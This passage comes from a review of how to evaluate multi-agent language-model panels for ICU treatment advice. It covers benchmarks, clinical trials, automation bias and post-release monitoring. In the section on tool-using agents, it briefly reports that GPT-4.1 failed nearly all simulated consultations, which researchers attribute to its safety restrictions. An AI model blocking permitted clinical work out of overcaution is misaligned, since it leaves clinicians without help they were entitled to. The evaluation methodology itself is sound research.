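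Asking a single model the same question several times and taking a vote can improve accuracy, because the vote filters out some random errors. Comparing a panel with only one answer from a single model therefore counts all of this gain as a benefit of the panel. If that one answer is short, the comparison overstates the panel's advantage further, because the agents write out their reasoning and the single model doesn't.

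Testing a few intermediate systems shows which part of the panel helps.

| System | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| One short answer | |
| One answer with written reasoning | Room to reason |
| Several reasoned answers and a vote | Repetition |
| Agents with roles, initial votes only | Roles |
| Full panel | Discussion |

All the systems should answer the same cases, so that the assessor can count the cases only one of them got right. Suppose that out of 300 cases, only the panel is right in 30 and only the baseline is right in 21. The panel leads by nine cases, or three percentage points, but two equally accurate systems would split those 51 cases at least this unevenly by chance about a quarter of the time.

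### Hard exam questions

In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, the result of comparing panels with a single model depends largely on the choice of baseline. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 862 multiple-choice questions from eight medical question sets, keeping only those that fewer than half of the models they tried had answered correctly. They then tested several ways of using each model, including two of the panel designs introduced earlier, MedAgents and MDAgents.

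| Model | One plain answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Repeated reasoning and a vote | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% | 19.7% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | about 18% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| o1-mini | about 25% | 28.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 33.0% | 32.3% | 32.4% | 35.2% |

With o3-mini, MDAgents beat a plain answer by 7.4 percentage points but beat step-by-step reasoning by only 2.2, or about 19 questions. With the other three models, it did worse than step-by-step reasoning. MedAgents, which four of the same researchers helped develop, did worse than step-by-step reasoning with all four models. A cheaper method, in which a single model takes on several personas, scored 34.5% with o3-mini, within a percentage point of the panel.

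The way Shao and colleagues chose the questions probably makes the plain answers look worse than they are. If a test keeps the questions that models got wrong the first time, almost any second attempt will look like progress. On the questions from MMLU-Pro, o3-mini went from 15.0% to 40.3% when the prompt asked for reasoning steps, although OpenAI had already trained this model to reason before answering. The researchers acknowledge that their selection is potentially circular.

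The study concludes that agents and reasoning models complement each other, since the best score came from combining them. That holds for o3-mini with MDAgents, and it is a reason to keep testing panels on stronger models. But the results better support the study's advice to pay for a better model before adding agents. Without agents, o3-mini was about as accurate as GPT-4o with various agent methods, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question.

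### Predicting ICU outcomes

*AgentRx* (Al Jorf and Shamout, 2026) compared single agents with panels on real ICU records from MIMIC-IV and related databases. The systems used data from a patient's first 48 hours in the ICU to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital and whether the stay would exceed seven days. Each patient had up to four types of data: a summary of their history, a series of measurements such as blood pressure, radiology reports and a chest X-ray. The test set for predicting death had 4,925 patients.

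The researchers measured calibration and discrimination, which is how well a system ranks patients by risk. They measured discrimination with AUROC, which here shows how well the predicted risks separate patients who died from survivors (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rather than how well agreement detects errors, as it did earlier.

Calibration is whether the predicted risks match actual rates. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the assessor groups patients with similar predicted risks and compares each group's average prediction with what happened:

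ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of patients × |average predicted risk − actual rate|)

Suppose the predicted risk of death is 10% for half the patients, of whom 14% die, and 30% for the other half, of whom 22% die. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.06, where lower values mean better calibration.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models tested.

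| System | Death: AUROC | Death: ECE | Long stay: AUROC | Long stay: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, one answer | 0.756 | 0.023 | 0.714 | 0.411 |
| Single agent, three reasoned answers averaged | 0.762 | 0.039 | 0.698 | 0.661 |
| Vote of agents | 0.748 | 0.111 | 0.710 | 0.046 |
| Debate | 0.631 | 0.091 | 0.644 | 0.121 |
| MedAgents | 0.662 | 0.034 | 0.634 | 0.019 |
| MDAgents | 0.624 | 0.110 | 0.584 | 0.138 |
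| MedPatch (trained on ICU data, not a language model) | 0.877 | 0.019 | 0.844 | 0.025 |

Single agents ranked patients much better than debate, MedAgents or MDAgents, but their lead over the vote for predicting death was only 0.008, well within the margin of error. Al Jorf and Shamout also conclude that single agents are better calibrated. This holds for predicting death with Qwen, but the vote was better calibrated for predicting long stays with all four main models.

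The agents in the vote and the debate each saw only one type of data, while the single agent saw everything, so the comparison mostly tests the effect of splitting up a patient's record. In a follow-up, four Qwen agents with the full data debated for up to three rounds. Their AUROC for predicting death was 0.707, which closed about 60% of the gap between the original debate and the single agent. For predicting long stays, however, giving every agent the full data lowered the debate's AUROC to 0.561, so missing data can't be the whole explanation for the panels' poor results.

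Traj-CoA did as well as the single agent at predicting death (0.762). In this design, several agents summarize parts of the measurements, and a final agent decides with direct access to the other data. An ICU panel could copy this by having its decision-maker read the record directly instead of relying on the other agents' reports.

The main models all had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. MedPatch, a conventional model trained for these tasks, beat every language-model system on AUROC. For a question with a measurable outcome, the assessor should include a conventional model trained for the task in the comparison.

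### Agents that search the web and use tools

An agent system can also gain from tools. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, February 2026) compared OpenManus running on Llama-4 with Llama-4 alone. OpenManus is an open-source system that plans its work in steps, searches the web and runs code. It doesn't vote, so it isn't a panel in the sense used here, but like a panel, it adds steps and cost.

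| Test | Llama-4 alone | Best OpenManus version | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations, exam cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 12 times as many | 32 s → 69 s |
| Simulated consultations, MIMIC-IV cases | 21.0% | 28.0% | 12 times as many | 25 s → 102 s |
| The 862 hard exam questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 106 times as many | 0.08 s → 20 s |
| Text questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14 times as many | 7 s → 11 s |

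The only statistically significant gain was on the 862 hard questions, the same set that Shao and colleagues used. Llama-4 alone used an average of 276 tokens per question, and the questions themselves average 147 tokens, so it probably wrote little or no reasoning. The panel is again being compared with a model that gives short answers, and some of the seven-point gain would probably have disappeared if Llama-4 had reasoned before answering.

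In the simulated consultations, the unmodified OpenManus did slightly worse than Llama-4 on exam cases (48.1%). The score rose to 56.5% when the researchers wrote a prompt for a physician's assistant, and to 60.3% when they also encouraged tool use. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions, which would also be easy to give to a single model. A baseline can also fail for reasons unrelated to medical ability. GPT-4.1 got only 1.4% of these cases right, which the researchers attribute to its internal safety restrictions.

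Hallucinations also remained after filtering. The researchers looked for invented patient replies and test results in the agents' reasoning. They report that their measures resolved 89.9% of hallucinations, but this figure compares the total in the original system with the number left after filtering in the best-customized version. In that version, the filter blocked 814 of 986 hallucinations (83%). The rest affected 36.0% of the exam cases and 33.5% of the MIMIC-IV cases.

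Diagnoses were about as accurate in cases with invented facts as in the others, perhaps because an invented fact sometimes led the agent to ask further questions. This is not very reassuring for an ICU, because if an agent invents a lactate result for the woman in septic shock, the doctor may act on it before anyone asks another question.

### Evidence in favor of more complex systems

#### ICU patients who look better than they are

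Some ICU patients seem comfortable while their blood pressure is dangerously low. In *CARE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built MIMIC-DOS, a test set of such cases from MIMIC-IV. It contains 1,000 moments at which a patient reported no pain and wasn't agitated or deeply sedated, but had spent more than five minutes of the past hour with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. The systems had to predict whether the patient's organ function would clearly worsen within 12 hours. The researchers chose equal numbers of patients who did and didn't worsen.

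Their system, also called CARE, works in four stages:

1. GPT-5 writes a scale of five risk categories without seeing any patient data, and local software places the patient on it.
2. A model on the hospital's own computers decides which further measurements it needs and retrieves them.
3. GPT-5 suggests how the category might change, knowing only the current category and the types of data available. Local software updates the category using the actual values.
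4. The local model makes the decision, and a program checks that the measurements support any alarm.

This division keeps patient data inside the hospital. The researchers compared the divided system with a single model's answer, a vote of three different models, and two forms of debate among those three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of worsening patients a system catches and the share of stable patients it does not flag, so random guessing would score about 50%.

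| System | Worsening patients caught | Stable patients identified | Balanced accuracy | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS alone | 19.8% | 83.4% | 51.6% | 1,155 |
| Vote of three models | 42.9% | 56.0% | 49.4% | 2,740 |
| Debate, answers exchanged each round | 27.5% | 74.4% | 50.9% | 12,912 |
| Debate, highest confidence wins | 33.6% | 66.2% | 49.9% | 20,458 |
| CARE with GPT-OSS | 52.2% | 57.0% | 54.6% | 7,772 |

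CARE did best, and it was the only system that got more than half the cases right in each group. But it led GPT-OSS alone by only three points, about the same as the margin of error on each figure. With the other two local models, CARE's balanced accuracy was 50.4% and 49.5%, no better than chance. A random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, reached 60.7% after training on 400 cases.

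When the researchers ran only the local model's data retrieval and final decision stages, the system reached 54.1%, so these two stages account for most of the small gain. Adding the GPT-5 stages mainly made the system raise more alarms. It caught 66 more of the 500 worsening patients but also raised 61 more false alarms among the 500 stable ones. In a smaller test in which symptoms and measurements both looked worrying, CARE led GPT-OSS by five points, so its advantage doesn't seem specific to conflicting evidence.

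Only 8.7% of patients in the full pool worsened. At that rate, about 10% of CARE's alarms would be correct, hardly better than chance. The comparison also doesn't equalize computation, since CARE used nearly seven times as many tokens as one answer and GPT-OSS didn't get seven attempts.

MIMIC-DOS also provides vote-failure rates for ICU predictions, though not for treatment. A vote among three models produced no valid majority in 0.6% of cases, and a debate ending in a vote produced none in 0.3%. The usual cause was an invalid ballot, as in the earlier example with two options.

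#### Cancer boards

Multi-agent panels resemble cancer boards, at which specialists meet to choose a patient's treatment. *Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLMs in Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making for Challenging Cancer Cases* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used data from real board meetings to compare single-agent and multi-agent systems. Systems in which agents with specialist roles talked to one another came closer to the boards' decisions than single agents did. This result is more relevant to treatment than exam results are, because the cases were hard and could have several valid answers. However, as a reference standard, a board's decision has the same weaknesses as any other recorded clinician action. Separating the effect of the roles from that of the conversation would also require testing agents that have roles but don't talk to one another.

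*Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (2025) reports a gain that looks larger. Three senior oncologists, who didn't know which system had produced each answer, scored the multi-agent system more than 0.8 points above the baseline on a five-point scale covering seven qualities, including professional style. The logic of the reasoning improved most, and the experts liked that the system linked tumor markers to scan findings. Doctors may well value such reports, but arguing better for the same treatment doesn't change the patient's outcome.

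Larger tests are becoming possible. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) contains 611 real cases with their discussions, transcribed from YouTube videos of cancer boards. It found substantial limitations in all kinds of current models, from general-purpose to medical ones. An assessor could use its cases to compare a panel's discussion with that of real specialists.

#### Separating the panel from the prompt

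*A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* studied patients having surgery for a torn aorta. It compared a single surgeon agent with the panel, each with and without statistics from earlier patients in the prompt. GPT-5 with both the panel and the statistics had an AUROC of 0.84, significantly higher than GPT-5 with neither. But adding the panel made no significant difference, whether or not the prompt included the statistics. The gain may therefore have come from the statistics, and comparing only the versions with both and with neither could not have separated their effect from the panel's.

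### What an extra minute and extra calls cost

Every extra model call adds cost, but calls add little delay if they run at the same time instead of waiting for earlier ones. Suppose each call independently has a 5% chance of stalling for a minute. If five agents vote at once, at least one stalls 23% of the time. A panel with five initial votes, a summary and five final votes makes 11 calls, and at least one stalls 43% of the time. The average response time may not show these delays, so the assessor should also report response times for the slowest 5% of runs.

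#### An urgent vasopressor decision

CARE took a median of 53 seconds per case, so a delay of about a minute is realistic for a system with several stages. For the woman in septic shock whose doctor is considering vasopressin, the delay may do no harm if the doctor raises norepinephrine and the nurse prepares vasopressin in the meantime. But the patient's blood pressure could change during that minute, so the software should check the latest reading before it shows the recommendation.

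If the doctor waits for the panel, its extra accuracy has to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose the panel is right 2.2 percentage points more often than a single model, which is its lead over step-by-step reasoning with o3-mini. If a wrong recommendation does 10 units of harm, as in the earlier deferral example, the panel prevents an average of 0.22 units per case. In that example, a ten-minute delay added 2 units of harm, or 0.2 per minute if the harm builds up evenly. One extra minute would therefore cancel nearly all of the benefit, and two would make the panel worse than the single model.

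#### A daily care plan

The panel can prepare care plans for the morning round overnight, when an extra minute of computing delays nobody. The doctor's time matters more, because if the panel's report takes one minute longer to read, that adds 20 minutes to a round of 20 patients. At a cancer board described in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, preparing each case took about 15 minutes, including the time two locally run models needed. A doctor checks each case before the meeting anyway, so the models added only a few minutes.

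The number of runs also differs. Suppose six of the 20 patients are on blood-pressure drugs and the system reviews each of these six patients every 15 minutes. The totals below use the tokens per case from the simulated consultations on exam cases.

| | Vasopressor advice | Daily care plan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 576 | 20 |
| Tokens, single model | 8.4 million | 0.3 million |
| Tokens, agent system | 97 million | 3.4 million |

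At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the agent system would cost about $487 a day for vasopressor advice and $17 for care plans. If a hospital runs models on its own computers, the load may be a bigger problem than the cost, because a queue delays urgent answers further.

### When a panel has earned its complexity

The studies above don't include a fair test of a panel on ICU treatment decisions. Until there is one, a sensible default is a single strong model that reasons, answers several times and shows the doctor how its answers split. A panel should replace it only if:

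- On new ICU treatment cases, the panel beats repeated answers from the same model with a vote, using the same data and number of tokens.
- The gain disappears when the assessor removes the roles or the discussion. Otherwise, the hospital should use the simpler version.
- The panel doesn't make more harmful recommendations, and its initial votes are at least as good at identifying errors as the split among the single model's answers.
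- Even its slow runs finish in time for the decision, and the benefit outweighs any harm from waiting and the extra time doctors spend reading.

A panel may also be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a single model, when no single model is allowed to see all the data, for example because different hospitals hold parts of the record. In AgentRx, the vote of agents that each saw one type of data ranked patients' risk of death nearly as well as the single agent did. The slightly worse ranking could be acceptable if it lets the data stay separate, provided the hospitals check the panel's calibration on their own patients.

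## Testing with clinicians and patients, and monitoring afterwards

A panel that beats a single model on recorded cases can still harm patients. Live data may be late, a doctor may follow a bad recommendation, or a good one may arrive after the doctor has acted. Testing should therefore move toward real care in stages and stop if the panel fails any stage.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
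|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective cases | The panel answers cases from old records | Accuracy, vote failures, inconsistency | What doctors would do with the advice |
| Silent running | The panel runs on live data, but the treating team can't see its output | Missing data, delays, accuracy on current patients | Effects on doctors or patients |
| Simulation | Clinicians treat simulated patients with the panel's advice | Whether they catch bad advice | Behavior under a real workload |
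| Supervised use | A few clinicians use the panel on real patients, and a safety team reviews every case | Fit with daily work, near misses | Whether patients do better |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides which patients or doctors get the advice | Effects on care and outcomes | Very rare harms, effects of later updates |
| Monitoring | The hospital keeps measuring after release | Gradual changes, rarer harms | What would have happened without the panel |

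### From old records to live patients

The most realistic retrospective test replays a patient's record hour by hour. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* replayed 317.5 patient-days from three databases, showing ICUGuardian only what staff had recorded by each hour. ICUGuardian anticipated 78.7% of 61 new treatments, such as starting a ventilator, compared with 41.0% for a single agent using the same model. But a replay can't show what an earlier alert would have achieved, because the patient's course is already fixed.

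Silent running tests the connection to the hospital's systems. The team should log which data had arrived when the panel ran, how long the answer took, and whether the patient's condition had changed by then. Physicians outside the treating team can grade the hidden recommendations, but they need a rule for what to do if a recommendation reveals an immediate danger, such as an overlooked allergy. Hidden output can also serve as the control in a trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *real time noma evaluation* lists an ICU trial, with an estimated 3,000 patients, that compares AI alerts shown to clinicians with alerts hidden from them.

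Before live use, clinicians can also compare the system's advice with what other clinicians did. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is the protocol for such a comparison, called a "Clinician Turing Test". The system being tested advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

#### Simulation with ICU physicians

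In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 ICU physicians in a simulated ICU with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, chose hourly doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug, saw an AI recommendation and chose again. The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves, and two were unsafe because they grossly over- or underdosed one or both treatments.

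The researchers asked whether the physicians would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion also count. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior physicians (70% versus 28%), so the results may not hold for a junior doctor who has nobody to ask. The nurse, following a script, persuaded two physicians, both junior, to let an unsafe recommendation through.

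Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't spend more time on the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart. The unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians had no time pressure, so they would probably miss more of a panel's subtler errors, such as extra fluid for the woman in septic shock who also has mild heart failure.

#### Supervised use

Early work in real hospitals has mostly involved documents and questionnaires. In a Seoul pilot listed in Tundra Space's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, 15 physicians worked some periods with ChatGPT and others without it. The pilot, which ended in May 2026, measured the physicians' views on usability, workload and confidence, not patient outcomes. TechTarget reports on a ten-week Stanford pilot in which 11 hospital physicians received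 AI-drafted summaries every night and decided whether to use them.

*PAUSE-Agents* (Amagai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a multi-agent pipeline that prepares handoff briefs for patients moving from the ICU to a ward, with a clinician in the loop. The name resembles that of ICU-PAUSE, a written handoff tool described in *Improving Communication in Intensive Care Unit to Ward Transitions*. Handoffs are a sensible place to start because a clinician can correct an omission before it affects care. However, a good handoff brief is not evidence that the same agents would choose the right drug.

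#### Reporting guidelines

DECIDE-AI is the guideline for reporting early clinical evaluations of AI decision support. SPIRIT-AI covers AI trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI covers trial results. TRIPOD-LLM applies to studies that use language models. Recent work on treatment decisions, such as *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), cites both DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD-LLM.

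Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the version of the AI, how they handled its inputs, how clinicians used its output and what errors it made. For a panel, the version should include every agent's model and prompt, the decision rule, and what the doctor's screen displayed.

### A treatment study in stroke

The closest evidence on treatment decisions comes from emergency stroke care. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for acute ischemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The system either chooses a treatment (a clot-dissolving drug, removal of the clot through a catheter, or standard medical therapy) or concludes that the patient has some other condition. It also classifies the cause of the stroke.

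The system uses one agent to summarize the case, a second to work through four diagnostic steps that specialists derived from guidelines, and a third to restrict the answer to the four options. The agents don't vote, so the system isn't a panel in the sense used here.

| Group | Cases | Model alone | With the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: past cases, first hospital | 1,055 | 54.6–73.7% | 68.7–85.1% |
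| B: past cases, second hospital | 721 | 58.7–69.8% | 67.1–81.3% |
| C: difficult published cases | 144 | 50.7–64.6% | 66.7–75.0% |
| D: new cases, first hospital | 161 | Physician experiment | Physician experiment |

The percentages are treatment accuracy across several models. They evidently leave out the weakest model, GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 46.4% alone and 54.1% with the framework on the pooled cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best with the framework, rising from 68.5% to 83.0%. Always choosing standard medical therapy would have been right in 51% of the cases in groups A to C. Yan and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.9%, but this is relative. Treatment accuracy rose by an average of 11.4 percentage points across the six models with pooled results.

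Some of that gain comes from the answer format. The standalone models wrote free text, which an automated grader had to interpret, while the framework chose from a list. In a test of the components, the fixed options added 3.8 points, the short reasoning steps added 6.3 and the summary added 0.6. A single prompt could include both the options and the reasoning steps, so the study supports structured prompting more than using several agents.

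The framework also reduced errors in the written output. The share of cases with an invented fact fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, averaged across models, and the share with an omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. The average safety rating rose from 3.70 to 4.01 out of 5. With DeepSeek-R1, 10.9% of cases still contained an invented fact and 14.7% an omission. Yan and colleagues suggest that such rates may be acceptable for decision support, but the rates seem high for decisions about clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding.

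#### Physicians with and without support

Twelve physicians with different levels of experience then chose treatments for the patients in group D. Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without the output of the DeepSeek-R1 version. The final decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team counted as the correct answer.

| Physicians | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.1% | 88.6% |
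| Junior stroke specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Junior nonspecialists | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Senior nonspecialists | 66.7% | 85.0% |

Expert specialists also improved, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The team had chosen standard medical therapy for 112 of the 161 patients (70%), so the unaided physicians did little better than they would have by always choosing it. Accuracy for each treatment would be more informative, because wrongly giving a clot-dissolving drug and wrongly withholding it harm patients in different ways.

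The number of decisions in the experiment is unclear. According to the paper, a single physician judged each case, which would mean 161 decisions. But the odds of a correct decision were 2.86 times as high with support (95% confidence interval 2.27 to 3.60), and an interval that narrow would require around 2,000 decisions. If all 12 physicians judged every case, there would be 1,932. With only 161 decisions, the interval would run from roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The benefit would still be statistically significant, but its size would be very uncertain.

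The physicians read case materials rather than treating patients in an emergency room. The study therefore didn't measure time to decision, usability, trust, how doctors handle uncertain advice, or patient outcomes. It excluded cases with incomplete information, competing emergencies or refused treatment, which are among those where advice is most likely to go wrong. The main results also don't separate the cases in which the advice was wrong from the rest. No group of physicians got help from a plain single model, so the experiment can't show that the multi-agent design helped them.

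### Randomized trials

Few trials have tested AI in actual care. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) reports 86 randomized evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings worldwide up to 2024. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (2026), a review of trials, describes the clinical impact of such systems as still uncertain.

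#### Feedback on sepsis care

*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in two San Diego emergency departments of a system that checks whether care met SEP-1, a US quality measure for sepsis with 63 steps. The system read each patient's record when they left the hospital and did not recommend treatment. It uses a majority vote over three runs of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

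The trial randomly assigned each physician, along with all of their patients, to one of two groups (cluster randomization). Half of the 66 physicians promptly received emailed feedback on their own cases. The others received feedback only if a case was in the small sample the hospital reports to the government, typically three to four months later. Care met the measure for 82.9% of 180 patients in the prompt-feedback group and 70.1% of 121 in the control group, an estimated improvement of 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4).

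Most of the improvement came from meeting the requirement to give 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram. A physician can also meet this requirement by documenting a reason to give less, such as heart failure. The increase in patients who received the full amount was not statistically significant, so better record-keeping may explain much of the result. The trial found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days or in ICU admissions, but it was too small to rule one out. The researchers registered the trial only afterwards, at the request of the journal's editors.

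The model agreed with expert reviewers on 92% of cases. Three experienced staff members checked every eligible case and made the final decision, so they could correct the other 8%. A doctor using a panel in an emergency has no such reviewers. The trial also can't show what voting contributed, because no group received feedback based on a single run.

#### A planned ICU trial

Trial NCT07293078 comes closer to testing ICU treatment advice. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, a copy of the registry record, it will assign about 1,000 adults entering medical ICUs to usual care or AI-assisted care. In the AI-assisted group, ChatGPT-5 will receive de-identified admission data and return a diagnosis, up to five alternatives and a ranked list of treatments. The main outcome is a composite of medical errors up to the seventh day in the ICU.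 Secondary outcomes include deaths within 90 days and ventilator-free days. A second copy of the record, *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, listed the trial as not yet recruiting on May 19, 2026.

The researchers will also generate the model's advice for the control group but hide it from the doctors. They can then see how often doctors reach the same conclusions, or make the same mistakes, without help. The record calls the trial unmasked in one place and double-blind in another. Doctors who receive the advice will know it, but the reviewers who judge errors after discharge won't know which group a patient was in.

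The trial is a limited guide to panels because it tests one model giving advice once, at admission. It also randomizes patients, so the same doctor may treat patients in both groups and apply the model's suggestions to patients in the comparison group, which would make the benefit look smaller. Randomizing doctors or whole units would reduce this problem. A trial of a panel would also need a group that gets advice from a single model, to test whether any benefit comes from using a panel.

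### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

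Doctors can also make the same mistake as an AI system without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong answer in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the consultations in which the diagnosis was hidden, the researchers might have attributed all 29 errors to seeing the AI's diagnosis.

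Physicians can be more likely to accept wrong advice when they think a source supports it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 answers changing from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

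ICU clinicians work under time pressure. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

It is not clear whether doctors should see the advice before or after forming their own view. In the diagnostic trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second and 75% without it. The difference between first and second was not statistically significant overall, but clinicians who saw the opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Asking for the doctor's plan first still makes sense when a panel is in early use, because that plan is the only record of what the doctor would have done without the advice.

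#### Showing the vote

A unanimous vote puts more pressure on people than a split one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 online workers to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. In one condition, participants answered, saw the predictions of three AI advisers and answered again. The ranges below cover the three tasks.

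| | Advisers unanimous | Advisers split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong | 21–42% | 60–75% |
| Switched to the majority's answer when it was right | 54–90% | 31–46% |
| Final answer correct after initial disagreement | 53–57% | 47–51% |

Seeing one dissenter helped people resist bad advice but also made them reject more good advice. With five advisers, accuracy improved after a four-to-one vote but not measurably after a three-to-two vote, and the closer split seems to have confused people. The participants weren't clinicians, and the advisers were simple statistical models that were right 70% of the time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another experiment, where showing people the components of an AI's advice mainly changed how often they agreed with it, not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

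Split votes will be common even if the panel works well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers choosing between two options produce a split with at least two votes on each side. For K advisers who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance is

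1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

If five agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they split three to two in 26% of cases. As with the two-to-one votes discussed earlier, a three-to-two majority is no more reliable than a single agent, so a doctor should trust it less than a wider majority. Hiding the vote removes the pressure to accept a unanimous recommendation, but it also removes the warning that a split provides, and the doctor then has to trust every recommendation equally.

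None of these experiments compared how clinicians respond to a unanimous vote, a split vote and no vote. A simulation could give ICU physicians the same recommendations in three formats: alone, with the initial vote count, or with the count and the strongest objection. Some wrong recommendations should be unanimous, because the vote count could make physicians more likely to accept them. The study should measure how often physicians accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice. Until then, a sensible rule from *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* is not to treat repeated agreement as a second opinion.

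### Monitoring after release

After release, the hospital needs to know whether the panel still performs as it did in testing. (It may also have legal duties to monitor the system.)

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vote-failure rate | Cases without a valid majority, out of all cases submitted | A new record format, a model update or harder cases |
| Override rate | Recommendations the doctor didn't follow, out of all shown | Better or worse advice, or more or less careful checking |
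| Harmful recommendations | Share that physicians grade as harmful in a random sample | A direct sign of danger |
| Time to decision | Minutes from request to treatment order, with the slowest 5% listed separately | Slow software, or advice that is hard to read |
| Subgroup differences | All of the above by age, sex, race and major illness | Unequal care, or differences in how sick the patients are |

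The override rate is easy to collect but can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are unsafe and doctors respond as they did in the simulation by Festor and colleagues. They would stop about 8 of the unsafe recommendations and 26 of the safe ones, an override rate of 34%. If the panel improves and only 5 are unsafe, the rate falls only to 32%. If the doctors stop checking, the rate falls to zero, which looks like a success. The hospital should therefore ask doctors for a short reason for each override and also review the recommendations they followed.

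Physicians should grade a random sample of cases using only the data available at the time. Language models can suggest extra cases for review, but they shouldn't replace the physicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four language-model judges unanimously approved 31 answers, but the stricter of two clinicians approved only 74% of them.

Time to decision should include the time the doctor spends reading and thinking. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

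Once doctors use the panel, its advice may influence their recorded actions, so those actions are no longer an independent comparison. Agreement could rise simply because doctors copy the advice. With ethical approval, the hospital could hide the advice in a small random share of cases, or record the doctor's plan before showing it.

Subgroup results take longer to accumulate. If physicians review 100 recommendations a week and 15% concern patients with kidney failure, they see only 15 such cases a week, or about 195 in three months. Meanwhile, the hospital can rerun stored cases with only the patient's stated race or sex changed.

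#### When a model or prompt changes

A new model version can change the advice even if its average accuracy stays the same. A new prompt, case summary, decision rule or laboratory format can do so too. The hospital should treat each of these as a new version of the panel and follow the same steps:

1. Record exactly what changed and keep the old version available.
2. Run both versions several times on a fixed set of local cases, including past failures, and compare the chosen options, vote failures and harmful recommendations.
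3. Have physicians review the cases in which the recommendation changed.
4. Run the new version silently on live data alongside the old one.
5. Release it to a few clinicians first, and recheck the deferral threshold.

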